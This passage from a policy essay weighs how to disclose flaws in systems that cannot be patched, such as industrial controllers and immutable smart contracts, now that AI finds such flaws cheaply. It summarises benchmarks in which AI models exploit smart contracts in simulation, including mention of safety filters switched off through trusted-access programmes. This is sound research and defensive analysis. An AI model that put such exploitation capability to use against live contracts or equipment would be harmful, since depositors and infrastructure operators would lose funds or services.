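The case for secrecy also weakens over time. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each month, they have about a 3% chance of finding it within three months but a 70% chance within ten years. The same flaw could therefore justify secrecy at first and publication later in the equipment's life. The formulas treat the decision as a single choice, but a finder can warn key owners first, give them time to act and then publish. This sequence is probably the best version of controlled publication, although someone must decide when private warnings have stopped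 helping.

### Warning some people before others

A 2026 case shows both the benefit and the danger of an early private warning. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs many websites. Wiz, another security company, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work in which PHP's maintainers prepared fixes while Cloudflare and other companies prepared protections for their customers.

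Syed and Khan note that Amazon Web Services reported that attackers tried to exploit the flaws before the public announcement, though it was unclear whether the attempts worked on real systems. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves or learned of them through a leak. Either way, the advance protections were useful because attackers already knew about the flaws. A company like Cloudflare can protect a great many websites at once, but no equivalent company protects most factory controllers.

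*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI based on the PHP work, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. An abandoned device has no maintainer, so a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a regulator or an industry body would have to decide, and would need to know who owns the device.

Syed and Khan propose treating private notice and publication as separate decisions. Permission to warn one group would not cover anyone else, and changing the text or the recipients would require new approval. An urgent warning can contain fewer technical details than a full advisory. Such a warning would suit owners who can only disconnect their equipment. In a test on invented cases, the researchers' software approved all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. The test did not measure whether real recipients would keep a warning private.

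Limiting findings to a small group also leaves out people who need the warning. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Project Glasswing's original secrecy terms drew this criticism, and that members may now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that members still see the findings first and choose whom to tell.

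Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity reviews for two US presidents, wants governments to play a larger part in disclosure. In the article that Schneier linked to, she argues that disclosure can no longer be reactive and fragmented, and that governments, makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders should coordinate it nationally and internationally. She counts unsupported old systems among the growing risks, but her main remedies are faster repairs, large-scale coordination of patches and investment in automated repair. The same organizations could also tell owners of systems that cannot be patched what to isolate. A government that learns of flaws early may also want to keep some for its own operations. Hathaway discusses this tension, which is harder to resolve when no patch will ever make the flaw useless.

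### Smart contracts with nobody to warn

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder being able to identify the product's maker and contact it privately. Neither is possible for many smart contracts. In *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database*, di Angelo and Salzer (2026) examined every smart-contract entry they could find in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, up to July 2026. Of the 568 entries, 542 concerned contracts already running on a blockchain and 26 concerned libraries and packages.

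The programmer, deployer and users of an individual smart contract are usually unknown. Someone who finds a flaw in it may therefore have no one to tell privately and no direct fix to offer, while a public report could show thieves which contract to attack. Di Angelo and Salzer conclude that such reports may be of limited value.

Most of the smart contract entries came from 2018, when one company filed 401 reports after apparently using a script to look for suspicious code. MITRE, which handled the requests, assigned about 500 identifiers that year. Finders submitted no more than 11 reports in any later year. The board that oversees the catalogue debated whether smart contracts belonged in it and accepted them without a formal vote. The researchers did not test whether the reported flaws were real, but they marked six as plainly wrong, including one where the supposedly flawed code was inactive.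 AI makes flaws easier to find, and could cause similar bursts in a public catalogue if finders published everything their models flagged.

Thieves can also act on a smart-contract flaw faster than on almost any other kind. An attacker who learns of a flaw in a pump's controller still has to reach the pump, but anyone can call a public contract and, if the flaw allows it, take the money at once. A public appeal for depositors to withdraw their funds also alerts thieves.

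### White-hat rescue and its limits

A white-hat rescuer usually has to exploit the flaw and briefly hold other people's money. The Security Alliance (SEAL), an organisation of blockchain security specialists, warns that a court could treat this as computer fraud or unlawful possession, even if the rescuer returns everything.

SEAL wrote its Safe Harbor agreement after thieves drained over $190 million from a service called Nomad in 2022. The theft took hours, and SEAL says people who could have helped did not step in because they had no legal protection. Under the agreement, a service announces in advance which contracts rescuers may enter, where they must send the money and how much they can keep as a reward. A rescuer accepts the offer by acting under its terms and has 72 hours to return the funds. SEAL says the services that have adopted the agreement, including the exchange Uniswap,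 hold more than $16 billion.

SEAL's *Whitehat Rescues* lists 24 rescues of assets worth roughly $77.7 million at the time, carried out between April 2022 and November 2025. Nomad accounts for $33 million of that, so some people did step in despite the legal risk. One pseudonymous rescuer, 0xc0ffeebabe, carried out ten of the 24. Five more took place on 3 November 2025, during an attack on the Balancer exchange and a copy of it, and saved about $17 million. The list shows that rescue is possible but has depended on a few skilled people who happened to be watching. The total does not measure what Safe Harbor has achieved, because it includes rescues from before the agreement existed.

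Safe Harbor applies only once an attack has begun or is imminent, such as when a thief's transaction is waiting for the blockchain to process it. A researcher whose AI model finds a flaw in a contract that is not yet under threat gets no protection for moving the money to safety. SEAL has a good reason for this limit, because otherwise a thief who was caught could claim to have been attempting a rescue. But when nobody can repair the contract, the safest time to move the money is before an attack is imminent.

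An ownerless contract cannot join, because someone has to make the offer and name an address for the rescued money. An agreement between a service and a rescuer also does not bind a prosecutor. It is good evidence that the rescuer had permission, which should discourage prosecution, but only a change in the law could guarantee immunity.

### What the law requires companies to reveal

Companies decide for themselves how to handle most of the flaws they know about. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital components to report certain vulnerabilities. As Sistany explains, the duty begins when attackers actively exploit a flaw. The manufacturer must then send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty also covers products already on the market, which helps with old equipment whose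 manufacturer still exists.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw itself, rates it as serious and decides not to fix it does not have to report it under this rule until somebody exploits it. Broader duties to handle vulnerabilities start on 11 December 2027. Sistany regards these duties as procedural, since a company must have a process for dealing with flaws but need not fix any particular flaw before a given release.

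As AI makes flaws cheaper to find, the gap between what companies and buyers know about them grows. Companies used to be unaware of most flaws in their products, but now they can have long lists of them. Sistany argues that the flaws left on such a list are worse than average, because engineers fix the cheap ones first, and those that are expensive to fix often lie deep in a product's design, where they are most useful to attackers. Buyers cannot see the list, so they cannot demand a lower price for a riskier product.

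Sistany argues that requiring manufacturers to report serious flaws as soon as they know of them would discourage them from looking, an objection that goes back to the security researcher Eric Rescorla. A company could comply by searching less, and regulators could not tell a product without flaws from one that had not been examined. The temptation to search less would be especially strong for unpatchable equipment, because the manufacturer would have to report a problem it could not fix.

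CISA's June directive, 26-04, avoids this problem for US federal agencies. The time an agency has to deal with a flaw starts when CISA lists the flaw as exploited or when the agency identifies it on its own machines, whichever comes first. Agencies must eliminate the most urgent flaws within three days. CISA can enforce this because agencies already had to report their vulnerabilities to a central dashboard, so it would notice if an agency stopped looking. No authority has comparable data on what manufacturers know.

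Sistany suggests that an auditor, a certification body or a purchase contract could give manufacturers a reason to deposit their lists of unfixed flaws with a trusted third party. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy a scanner unless its manufacturer agreed to do this. If the manufacturer later closed, the third party could warn the scanner's owners privately. Today, nobody can do that when a manufacturer closes without passing on its records.

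## The case for isolating and replacing the systems

A utility that gets an early private warning about its controllers still has to act on the warning. Supporters of a fifth policy would put most of the money and attention into isolating and replacing these systems. They think governments and AI companies argue too much about who may look for flaws and do too little about equipment that a single flaw can bring down.

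In early May 2026 the US administration met the heads of five technology companies to discuss Mythos Preview. It proposed vetting AI models before release, much as the FDA approves medical products. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* calls this instinct understandable but considers weak infrastructure the larger problem. Steffenson, who works at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, takes a similar view of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. The programme "may buy time", Steffenson writes, but attackers will keep improving, so operators should reduce what an attacker can reach.

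### Defences that do not wait for a patch

In the April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan sort systems by how easy they are to patch and how easy it is to confirm that a reported flaw is real. An ordinary web application is easy to patch, and its flaws are easy to confirm. Industrial equipment is hard to patch, while flaws in a cloud platform made of thousands of interacting services are hard to confirm. Schneier and Raghavan recommend wrapping both of these harder kinds of system in tightly controlled layers.

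One such layer is the firewall mentioned earlier, which the owner can update constantly while the controller behind it stays the same. Schneier and Raghavan call such measures "bog-standard" and expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, perhaps after a few years of constant hacks.

Many industrial-security specialists already work this way. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, sorts flaws by how soon an operator needs to act. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual review, only 3% of the flaws it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action. Operators could deal with another 71% through compensating controls or at the next maintenance shutdown, and could ignore 27%. (The figures are rounded.) If these ratings are right, an operator who cannot patch is in much less trouble than a browser maker who cannot patch.

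The ratings may become outdated, however. Sistany points out that judging a flaw too hard to exploit assumes a price for an attacker's time. Security certificates for products such as smartcards score attacks partly by the hours and expertise they require, and certifiers reassess them when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attackers' work becomes cheaper. The same objection applies to any flaw that Dragos put in its lowest group because exploiting it would take too much skill. It applies less to flaws in that group that give an attacker nothing useful.

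### What each barrier stops

An owner has to start with an *inventory*, a list of the equipment on the network, what it connects to and how long its maker will support it. Lee notes that old industrial devices are fairly easy to recognise from their network traffic. An inventory lets the owner find equipment that should never have been online, though it doesn't block attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), produced with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, counted nearly 20 million industrial devices and services visible on the public internet, and reported a 332% increase in such exposure. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, and a visible device is not necessarily a vulnerable one. An ordinary inventory doesn't list the software libraries inside each device.

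*Network segmentation* divides a network into zones and limits the traffic between them. It suits industrial equipment because that equipment is predictable. A pump controller may only need to exchange data with an operator's screen and an engineer's workstation, so the owner can block all other traffic without knowing about any particular flaw. Segmentation stops an intruder who has broken into an office computer from reaching the controller directly, but it doesn't stop one who takes over the engineer's workstation, because the controller is supposed to accept commands from that machine.

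Intruders often come in through an approved route. Compromised remote-access logins had played a part in 73% of all the incidents Dragos had handled. Its staff also found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of their assessments. Dragos's clients may not be typical, but the second figure suggests that many plants have yet to properly separate the two networks, the measure this policy relies on most.

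*Virtual patching* means blocking attacks on a flaw before they reach the flawed device. A firewall upstream inspects the traffic and drops anything that matches a known attack. This can protect a device whose maker went out of business years ago, and the owner can usually install the filter without stopping the machinery. But the filter misses attacks that its rules were not written to catch, and it may be unable to read encrypted traffic. It also cannot stop an attacker who reaches the device without passing through the firewall.

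A *one-way link*, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A power station can use one to send readings to head office, and nobody there, including an intruder, can send commands back through it. The link is stronger than a firewall because the limit is physical. It is unsuitable where the plant needs instructions from outside, and it also blocks legitimate updates and remote repairs.

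An *air gap* is the complete absence of a network connection. It would stop every remote attack if it lasted, but Lee considers permanent separation unlikely. Someone may set up a temporary wireless connection so that a contractor can move a file or a manufacturer can fix an urgent fault remotely, and then leave it in place. Similarly, staff who find a one-way link inconvenient can add another route beside it. Either barrier can be bypassed like this even if it was set up correctly, so an owner who relies on an air gap has to keep checking that it still exists.

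Barriers such as firewalls and remote-access gateways can also fail, because they are computers with flaws of their own. Dragos tracks a group of intruders that specialises in exploiting these flaws before owners install the patches. If the firewall in front of an unsupported controller is also unsupported, its flaws cannot be patched either.

### Why filters depend on disclosure

Segmentation and air gaps largely avoid the need to argue about disclosure, as supporters of containment sometimes say, but virtual patching does not, because whoever writes a filter for a specific attack has to know about the flaw. If a finder keeps a controller's flaw secret indefinitely, firewall companies cannot block attacks on it. But telling twenty firewall companies creates twenty possible sources of a leak, and a skilled attacker may be able to learn something about the flaw from the filter itself.

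Published warnings often don't tell owners how to protect these systems. Dragos found that a quarter of the advisories it examined offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk, and it had to supply alternative advice for 52%. In some investigations, it reported flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. During that time, other owners would have had little reason to add a filter for those flaws.

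Researchers who analysed CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws found that most entries could affect industrial systems, but only 13% came with a workaround or mitigation from the maker. They reported early success in working out workarounds and mitigations from the characteristics of the flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in old equipment could do this before publication and include in the warning which traffic owners should block or which connection they should cut.

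Sometimes the maker recommends containment because it has no patch to offer. Dialectica, a consultancy, says no patch can fix a severe flaw in controllers made by Rockwell Automation. Rockwell's advice includes segmenting networks, isolating engineering workstations and securing a physical switch on the controller. Attackers were already using the flaw when federal agencies warned about it in April 2026, so keeping it secret would not have protected anyone.

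### WannaCry in the NHS

The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 is a good test of this policy because it hit both computers that hospital staff could have patched and medical equipment that they could not. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it locked files and demanded a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other NHS services in England. The worm locked 34 trusts out of their devices, and another 46 reported disruption but were not counted as infected.

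Old equipment was the smaller part of the problem, because most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, including some MRI scanners that only the vendors could update. NHS officials said the vendors' support was often poor.

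According to the National Audit Office, managing their internet-facing firewalls would have guarded trusts against infection whether or not they had patched. Isolating the XP scanners from the rest of the network would also have protected them. Neither measure required anyone to find the flaw first. This is strong historical evidence for containment, because one well-known measure would have covered both the machines that staff could patch and the ones they could not.

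Isolation also caused some of the disruption. Many of the 46 trusts had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, without timely central advice, and their staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals that disconnected scanners could not send images to doctors elsewhere in the building. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, though NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. A hospital that plans for isolation can decide before an attack which connections a scanner needs and how staff will manage without the others.

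The government had also relied on advice. In 2014 it told trusts that they needed robust plans to leave Windows XP by April 2015. Before the attack, NHS Digital inspected the security of 88 trusts. All of them failed, but NHS Digital had no power to make them improve. On the evening of the attack, a researcher found a way to switch the worm off, which spared the health service worse disruption.

### When repairs cannot keep up

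A simple queueing model explains why finding more flaws can leave an organisation less safe. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats confirmed flaws as jobs arriving at a repair shop. Let *B* be the number waiting, *a* the number that arrive each month and *μ* the most that staff can fix in a month. The backlog then changes at the rate

*dB/dt* = *a* − min(*B*, *μ*)

If ten flaws arrive each month and staff can fix eight, the backlog grows by two a month. AI multiplies the number of arrivals. A team that receives four confirmed flaws a month and can fix twelve keeps up until AI more than triples that number.

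For a system that nobody can patch, *μ* is zero, so every confirmed flaw stays in the queue. Because nobody adds code to a frozen controller, it doesn't gain new flaws the way a browser does with each release, and the queue eventually stops growing once searchers have found all the existing ones. A sensible owner would plan the barriers as if every flaw had already been found.

Verizon's figures show that organisations can fall behind on repairs even where repair is possible. They fully fixed 26% of the known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. CyberScoop reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon's report compares the situation to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the repair data and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. According to Sistany's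 account of those data, the workload grew by 78%, to 527.3 million instances of a flaw on a machine, while the median time to close the ones that staff did fix stayed at nine days.

AI-assisted discovery probably did not cause the fall. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the recent surge, so organizations were already falling behind on repairs before the extra work arrived.

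Faghani also models the chance that an attack spreads from one machine to the next. It depends on the strength of the connection, how well segmentation blocks the attack, and the number of known, unfixed flaws in the second machine. With the parameter value Faghani mostly uses, a machine's susceptibility, on a scale from zero to one, is about 0.42 with one such flaw and 0.94 with five. Beyond that, more flaws make little difference to the spread, but containment makes a large one. This favours the fifth policy for equipment with many known flaws. For equipment that nobody has examined, it favours secrecy, because the first known flaw increases susceptibility the most.

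Faghani ran simulations on networks of 260 invented systems, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast as before. Lower scores are better.

| Measure | Unfixed flaws per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Cut the strength of connections by 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Do both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Faghani concludes that segmentation can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair does. In these results, however, doubling repairs lowered the risk score much more than segmentation did. An owner who cannot patch can use only the option in the middle row, which is the worst of the three.

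An attack dies out if each compromised machine passes it to fewer than one other machine, on average, before somebody contains it. Suppose the usual number is two. If segmentation cuts the connections between machines by 60%, the number falls to 0.8 and the attack fades. If the usual number is four, the same cut leaves 1.6, and the attack keeps spreading, but more slowly. Partial segmentation may therefore achieve very little even when somewhat stricter segmentation would stop the outbreak.

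None of these numbers comes from a real network. The model also assumes that attackers know exactly the flaws that defenders know, so a flaw becomes dangerous only once it enters the repair queue. This makes discovery look worse than it is, because attackers can also find flaws that the owner doesn't know about.

### Fewer flaws before the code is frozen

Flaws in a system that can't be patched are easiest to fix before it is deployed. Ordinary testing tries many cases but can miss the one that exposes a flaw. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification in every case, and a computer checks the proof. If the specification rules out a category of mistake, such as reading outside the memory set aside for a task, the code covered by the proof contains no mistakes of that kind.

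Immutable contracts and code in read-only memory are good candidates for formal proof, because they are often small and their developers have only one chance to get them right. But a proof shows only that code meets its specification. Developers could prove that a lending contract always uses the price it receives from an outside source, and thieves could still rob it by supplying a false price. Sistany makes this point about trust boundaries, the places where one part of a system accepts information from another as true. If the specification puts a boundary in the wrong place, the proof will not reveal the mistake. Sistany also warns that a team facing a deadline may weaken a specification until the proof succeeds. In an immutable contract, developers could not fix any resulting flaw after deployment.

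Developers of smart contracts can also build in a *pause function*, which lets a named person or group halt some or all of a contract's operations. If somebody notices a theft in its first minutes, a pause can save most of the money, though it doesn't fix the flaw. As with upgradeable contracts, users have to trust whoever holds the key, because the holder, or a thief who steals the key, can freeze everyone's money. A developer can limit this power by making it expire after a year or by letting users withdraw during a pause, but allowing withdrawals is dangerous if the flaw is in the withdrawal code.

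As a similar safeguard, some developers delay every upgrade by several days so that users who dislike a change can withdraw their money first. But the delay also holds up urgent repairs, and anyone who reads the pending code may be able to work out what flaw it is meant to fix.

For physical equipment, Steffenson recommends identifying the functions that must not fail and "engineering the most catastrophic failure modes out of digital reach", an option that smart-contract developers lack. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, whatever the controller does. An attacker who has taken over the controller could still stop production, but could not burst that tank. This approach does not require disconnecting the whole plant, and it works equally well against undiscovered flaws.

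### Required support and orders to remove

Regulators can shorten the time equipment goes without patches by making manufacturers support it for longer. They have started to do so, mostly for new products.

In the United States, the 2023 medical-device rules described earlier require a manufacturer to submit a plan for monitoring and dealing with flaws, supply a list of the device's software components, and provide patches on a regular schedule, or sooner for critical flaws. Hospital staff can use the component list to check which devices contain a flawed library. But the rules set no minimum support period and do not require hospitals to retire older devices.

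From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to handle security flaws for at least five years after selling a product, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. If the expected use is longer, the manufacturer must take that into account. Five years is a long time to support a cheap camera, but an industrial controller may run for thirty. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and its support requirements generally don't cover products already on the market when they take effect.

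Removal orders apply to equipment that is already installed. In February 2026 CISA issued a directive on *edge devices*, such as routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*, US civilian agencies had to install supported software at once where the maker offered it, with exceptions for critical functions. They had three months to report which devices on CISA's list they owned, and they have until February 2027 to remove those that have lost support.

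The justification for isolating and replacing an unsupported device is that it endangers others as well as its owner. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), published jointly with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that hackers working for governments use such devices to get into the modern, supported systems behind them. CISA urges other organisations to follow the directive but cannot compel them.

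The directive sensibly targets equipment that is easy to replace. An agency can buy a new router and swap it in over a weekend, whereas replacing a water plant's controllers may mean rewriting the programs that run the pumps. CISA's June directive is better suited to equipment like those controllers, because a flaw can drop to a less urgent tier when the agency takes the affected system off the internet. The flaw moves back up if attackers start to use it.

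### Who pays

The owner usually pays for isolation and replacement, and often has little money. Steffenson argues that redesigning a plant once is becoming more competitive with paying for ever more monitoring and staff, which is plausible, but gives no figures. Operators also have a reason to delay isolation, since remote connections save them money every day and a barrier saves money only if there is an attack.

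The costs of doing nothing are a little better documented. The National Audit Office found in 2017 that nobody had calculated what WannaCry cost the NHS. The Department of Health and Social Care later estimated about £92 million, most of it spent on restoring and improving computer systems after the attack. Protection would probably have cost a good deal less, since better firewall settings would have been enough in this case.

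No comparable estimate exists for replacing the unpatchable controllers in a country's water or power systems. The closest American precedent is the order to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from small telephone and internet networks. That order was based on distrust of the makers rather than a lack of patches, but like many water and power systems, the networks often belonged to small companies in rural areas. The Federal Communications Commission put the eligible cost at about $4.98 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 and did not cover the rest until December 2024. In the meantime, many carriers removed only part of the equipment, and some warned they might have to shut down parts of their networks.

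A small waterworks could not switch off its pumps to wait out a shortfall like that. If a government ordered it to replace its controllers but didn't pay for them, it would probably keep the old ones running and hope that nobody checked. Segmentation is cheaper and quicker, so it is the more realistic demand for the next few years. During that time, an AI developer's decision to delay a model could still matter to the town.

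## Evidence from smart contracts

Smart contracts provide the most precise evidence of what AI can do to systems that cannot be patched, because anyone can see how much money each contract holds. Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day, let a model attack a contract in the copy, and measure how much it steals without touching real funds.

### Simulated thefts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI models on SCONE-bench, a benchmark that researchers working with Anthropic published in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, a model had eight attempts of up to an hour each to find the flaw and write a program that took money from a simulated copy. Between them, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

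The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the researchers also did a separate count for contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these 34 contracts, taking up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had succeeded in only 2% of such cases.

Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits by themselves. The benchmark leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people. The researchers also pointed each model at a contract they already knew to be flawed, whereas a real thief has to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one.

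*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., May 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 newer thefts, all reported after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The researchers calculated that the simulated takings of Anthropic's models had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate depends heavily on whether a model succeeds on a few rich contracts, such as Truebit, one of the 12, from which a real thief took about $26 million. Mythos Preview's success on all 12 is better evidence of progress, although the sample is small. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so AI can probably do at least this well now.

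Among 48 contracts that thieves exploited in 2025, Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. The complexity of the contract's code had almost no link to the amount, and how long the contract had been running made little difference. These findings suggest a simple precaution for immutable contracts. Since balances are public, somebody could list the abandoned contracts that hold the most money and urge depositors to withdraw before anyone finds a flaw.

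### Two flaws in live contracts

On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Developers had launched the contracts on one blockchain in the previous six months and published their source code. Each contract's token had at least $1,000 available for trading. Working on copies, both models found two previously unknown flaws, and exploiting them would have yielded $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476.

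The first flaw put about $2,500 at risk. The researchers tried to reach the developers through contact details in the source code but got no answer. They then began arranging a rescue with SEAL, a blockchain security group. Meanwhile, an anonymous white hat working independently recovered all the money and returned it to its owners.

The researchers could find no way to contact the developer about the second flaw. An attacker independently exploited the flaw four days after the models found it and took about $1,000.

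Coordinated disclosure failed both times because the researchers could not reach a developer, so the outcome depended on whether an honest person or a thief got to the money first. Keeping the flaws secret would not have protected either contract, since an outsider found each flaw independently. But two small contracts are too little evidence to establish how often this happens, and the flaws a 2025 model could find were perhaps also the ones other people were most likely to find.

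The scan barely covered its costs. Let *p* be the share of contracts with a usable flaw, *V* the average amount a thief could take from one of them, and *c* the cost of searching one contract. A thief makes money on average if

*pV* > *c*

Two of the 2,849 contracts had an exploitable flaw. A thief could take an average of $1,847 from each of the two, and searching a contract cost $1.22. The thief could therefore have expected about $1.30 per contract searched, a profit of eight cents. A rescuer who returned the money and kept a reward of, for example, 10% could have expected only 13 cents per contract. The cost of searching would have to fall to about a ninth of its level for the rescuer to break even.

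Costs are falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed to produce a working exploit fell by 70%. But searching abandoned contracts becomes profitable for thieves well before it does for rescuers, so rescuers would need outside funding. Checking a single contract before launch, however, costs a developer about a dollar at these prices.

### Why the researchers published the benchmark

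A thief could use SCONE-bench to compare models or improve an attacking tool. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this risk but argued that attackers already had strong financial reasons to build such tools themselves. The researchers wanted defenders to be able to test and fix their contracts before an attack. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues also released the updated data and the software that runs the tests.

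Thieves had already exploited every contract in the benchmark, so publishing it did not point them to new targets. The case for publishing is convincing for contracts that have not launched, because developers can still change the code. It is weaker for immutable contracts already in use, which nobody can fix. The benchmark helps their depositors only if someone uses it to find money that needs rescuing.

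### Finding, exploiting and repairing

SCONE-bench counts only thefts, so it doesn't show whether models are better at stealing money than at protecting it. Three other studies each tested at least two of three skills: finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it.

*Introducing EVMbench* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI worked on with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. The test uses 117 serious smart contract flaws from 40 security reviews, most of them from public competitions to find mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting the flaws, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. Some stopped searching after finding one, and others repaired a flaw but broke something else in the contract.

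In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) suspected that models had seen many of these flaws during training, so they collected 22 real thefts that happened after all the models they tested had been released. The best agent found the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. They then gave five agents six hours on each theft, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three tests, built from 541 real thefts on nine blockchains. To pass the first task, an agent has to name the kind of flaw and the part of the contract that contains it. The exploit task gives the agent both facts and scores it on how much of the real thief's profit it can match. In the repair task, a fix counts only if it stops the original attack and still lets honest users' past transactions go through.

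| Test | Finding | Exploiting | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EVMbench | 45.6% | 71.0% | Weaker than exploiting |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 recent thefts | 65% | 0 of 110 attempts | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

These are the best scores in each test. The 45.6% comes from Peng and colleagues, who cite a slightly different version of EVMbench with 120 flaws. The percentages aren't directly comparable because each test defines success differently.

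EVMbench concludes that finding flaws is the main obstacle and that exploiting them afterwards is fairly easy. With hints, an agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7%. Peng and colleagues say their 110 failures contradict this. Their agents often identified the flaw but could not work out how the contract interacted with others, or gave up after several failed transactions. Zhou, a co-author, works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company, and the paper recommends combining AI with human reviewers, a service such companies sell. But the failures are easy to check, since each attempt either made a profit or did not.

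Those failures are harder to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 alone had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. SCONE-bench gave models eight attempts and a large simulated starting balance, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens they needed. Peng and colleagues also ran their tests before Mythos Preview came out. Some of the gap between 0 of 110 and 12 of 12 probably reflects real progress, but the studies can't show how much.

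In CyberChainBench, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, knew the type and location of each flaw and on average matched 43.7% of the real thief's profit, at a cost of $2.39 per case. A public warning that named a frozen contract and gave those two facts would substantially help a thief with a good model, though it would not guarantee a theft. A warning should therefore tell depositors to withdraw their funds but should not say where the flaw is.

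Huang and colleagues also found that the strongest closed models were only slightly ahead of a much cheaper open-weight one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% on exploitation at 37 cents per case, against 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 at $4.45. The researchers used trusted-access programmes to turn off safety filters where they could. A thief without such access could use DeepSeek instead. This weakens the case for protecting smart contracts by restricting closed models, at least those about as capable as Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview may be far enough ahead that restricting it would give defenders some time.

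Repair scores were low, but better repairs would not have helped most of these contracts, because 388 of the 541 (72%) did not use a proxy that lets someone replace the code. The other 153 could be patched only if someone with the upgrade right was available and willing to install the repair. For an immutable contract, the ability to exploit a flaw may be more useful than the ability to repair it, since a white-hat rescue usually depends on exploiting the flaw.

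Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% also kept legitimate transactions working. In effect, the model had usually paused the contract instead of repairing it. An operator might accept a pause for a few hours during a theft, but not as a permanent fix.

The safest time to use any of these models is before a contract launches. Six of the 22 thefts that Peng and colleagues studied exploited flaws that all or nearly all of the agents found, so a quick search by the developers might have prevented those thefts. Four others exploited flaws that every agent missed. The best agent in the re-evaluation missed more than half of the EVMbench flaws. A clean AI review therefore doesn't prove that an immutable contract is safe.

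### Truebit and contracts with unpublished code

The largest 2026 theft in Anthropic's test was from Truebit, a computing service on the Ethereum blockchain. On 8 January an attacker took 8,535 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $26.6 million. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that the contract was five years old and that Truebit said it was in contact with law enforcement. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* adds that a second attacker took $224,000.

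Truebit had not published the contract's source code or any security audit, according to Rekt's *Truebit*. Someone still publicly raised concerns about the contract in 2021. Rekt describes the contract as a proxy, so Truebit's operators may have been able to replace its code. If so, the theft shows the danger of neglecting an old contract rather than of making one immutable.

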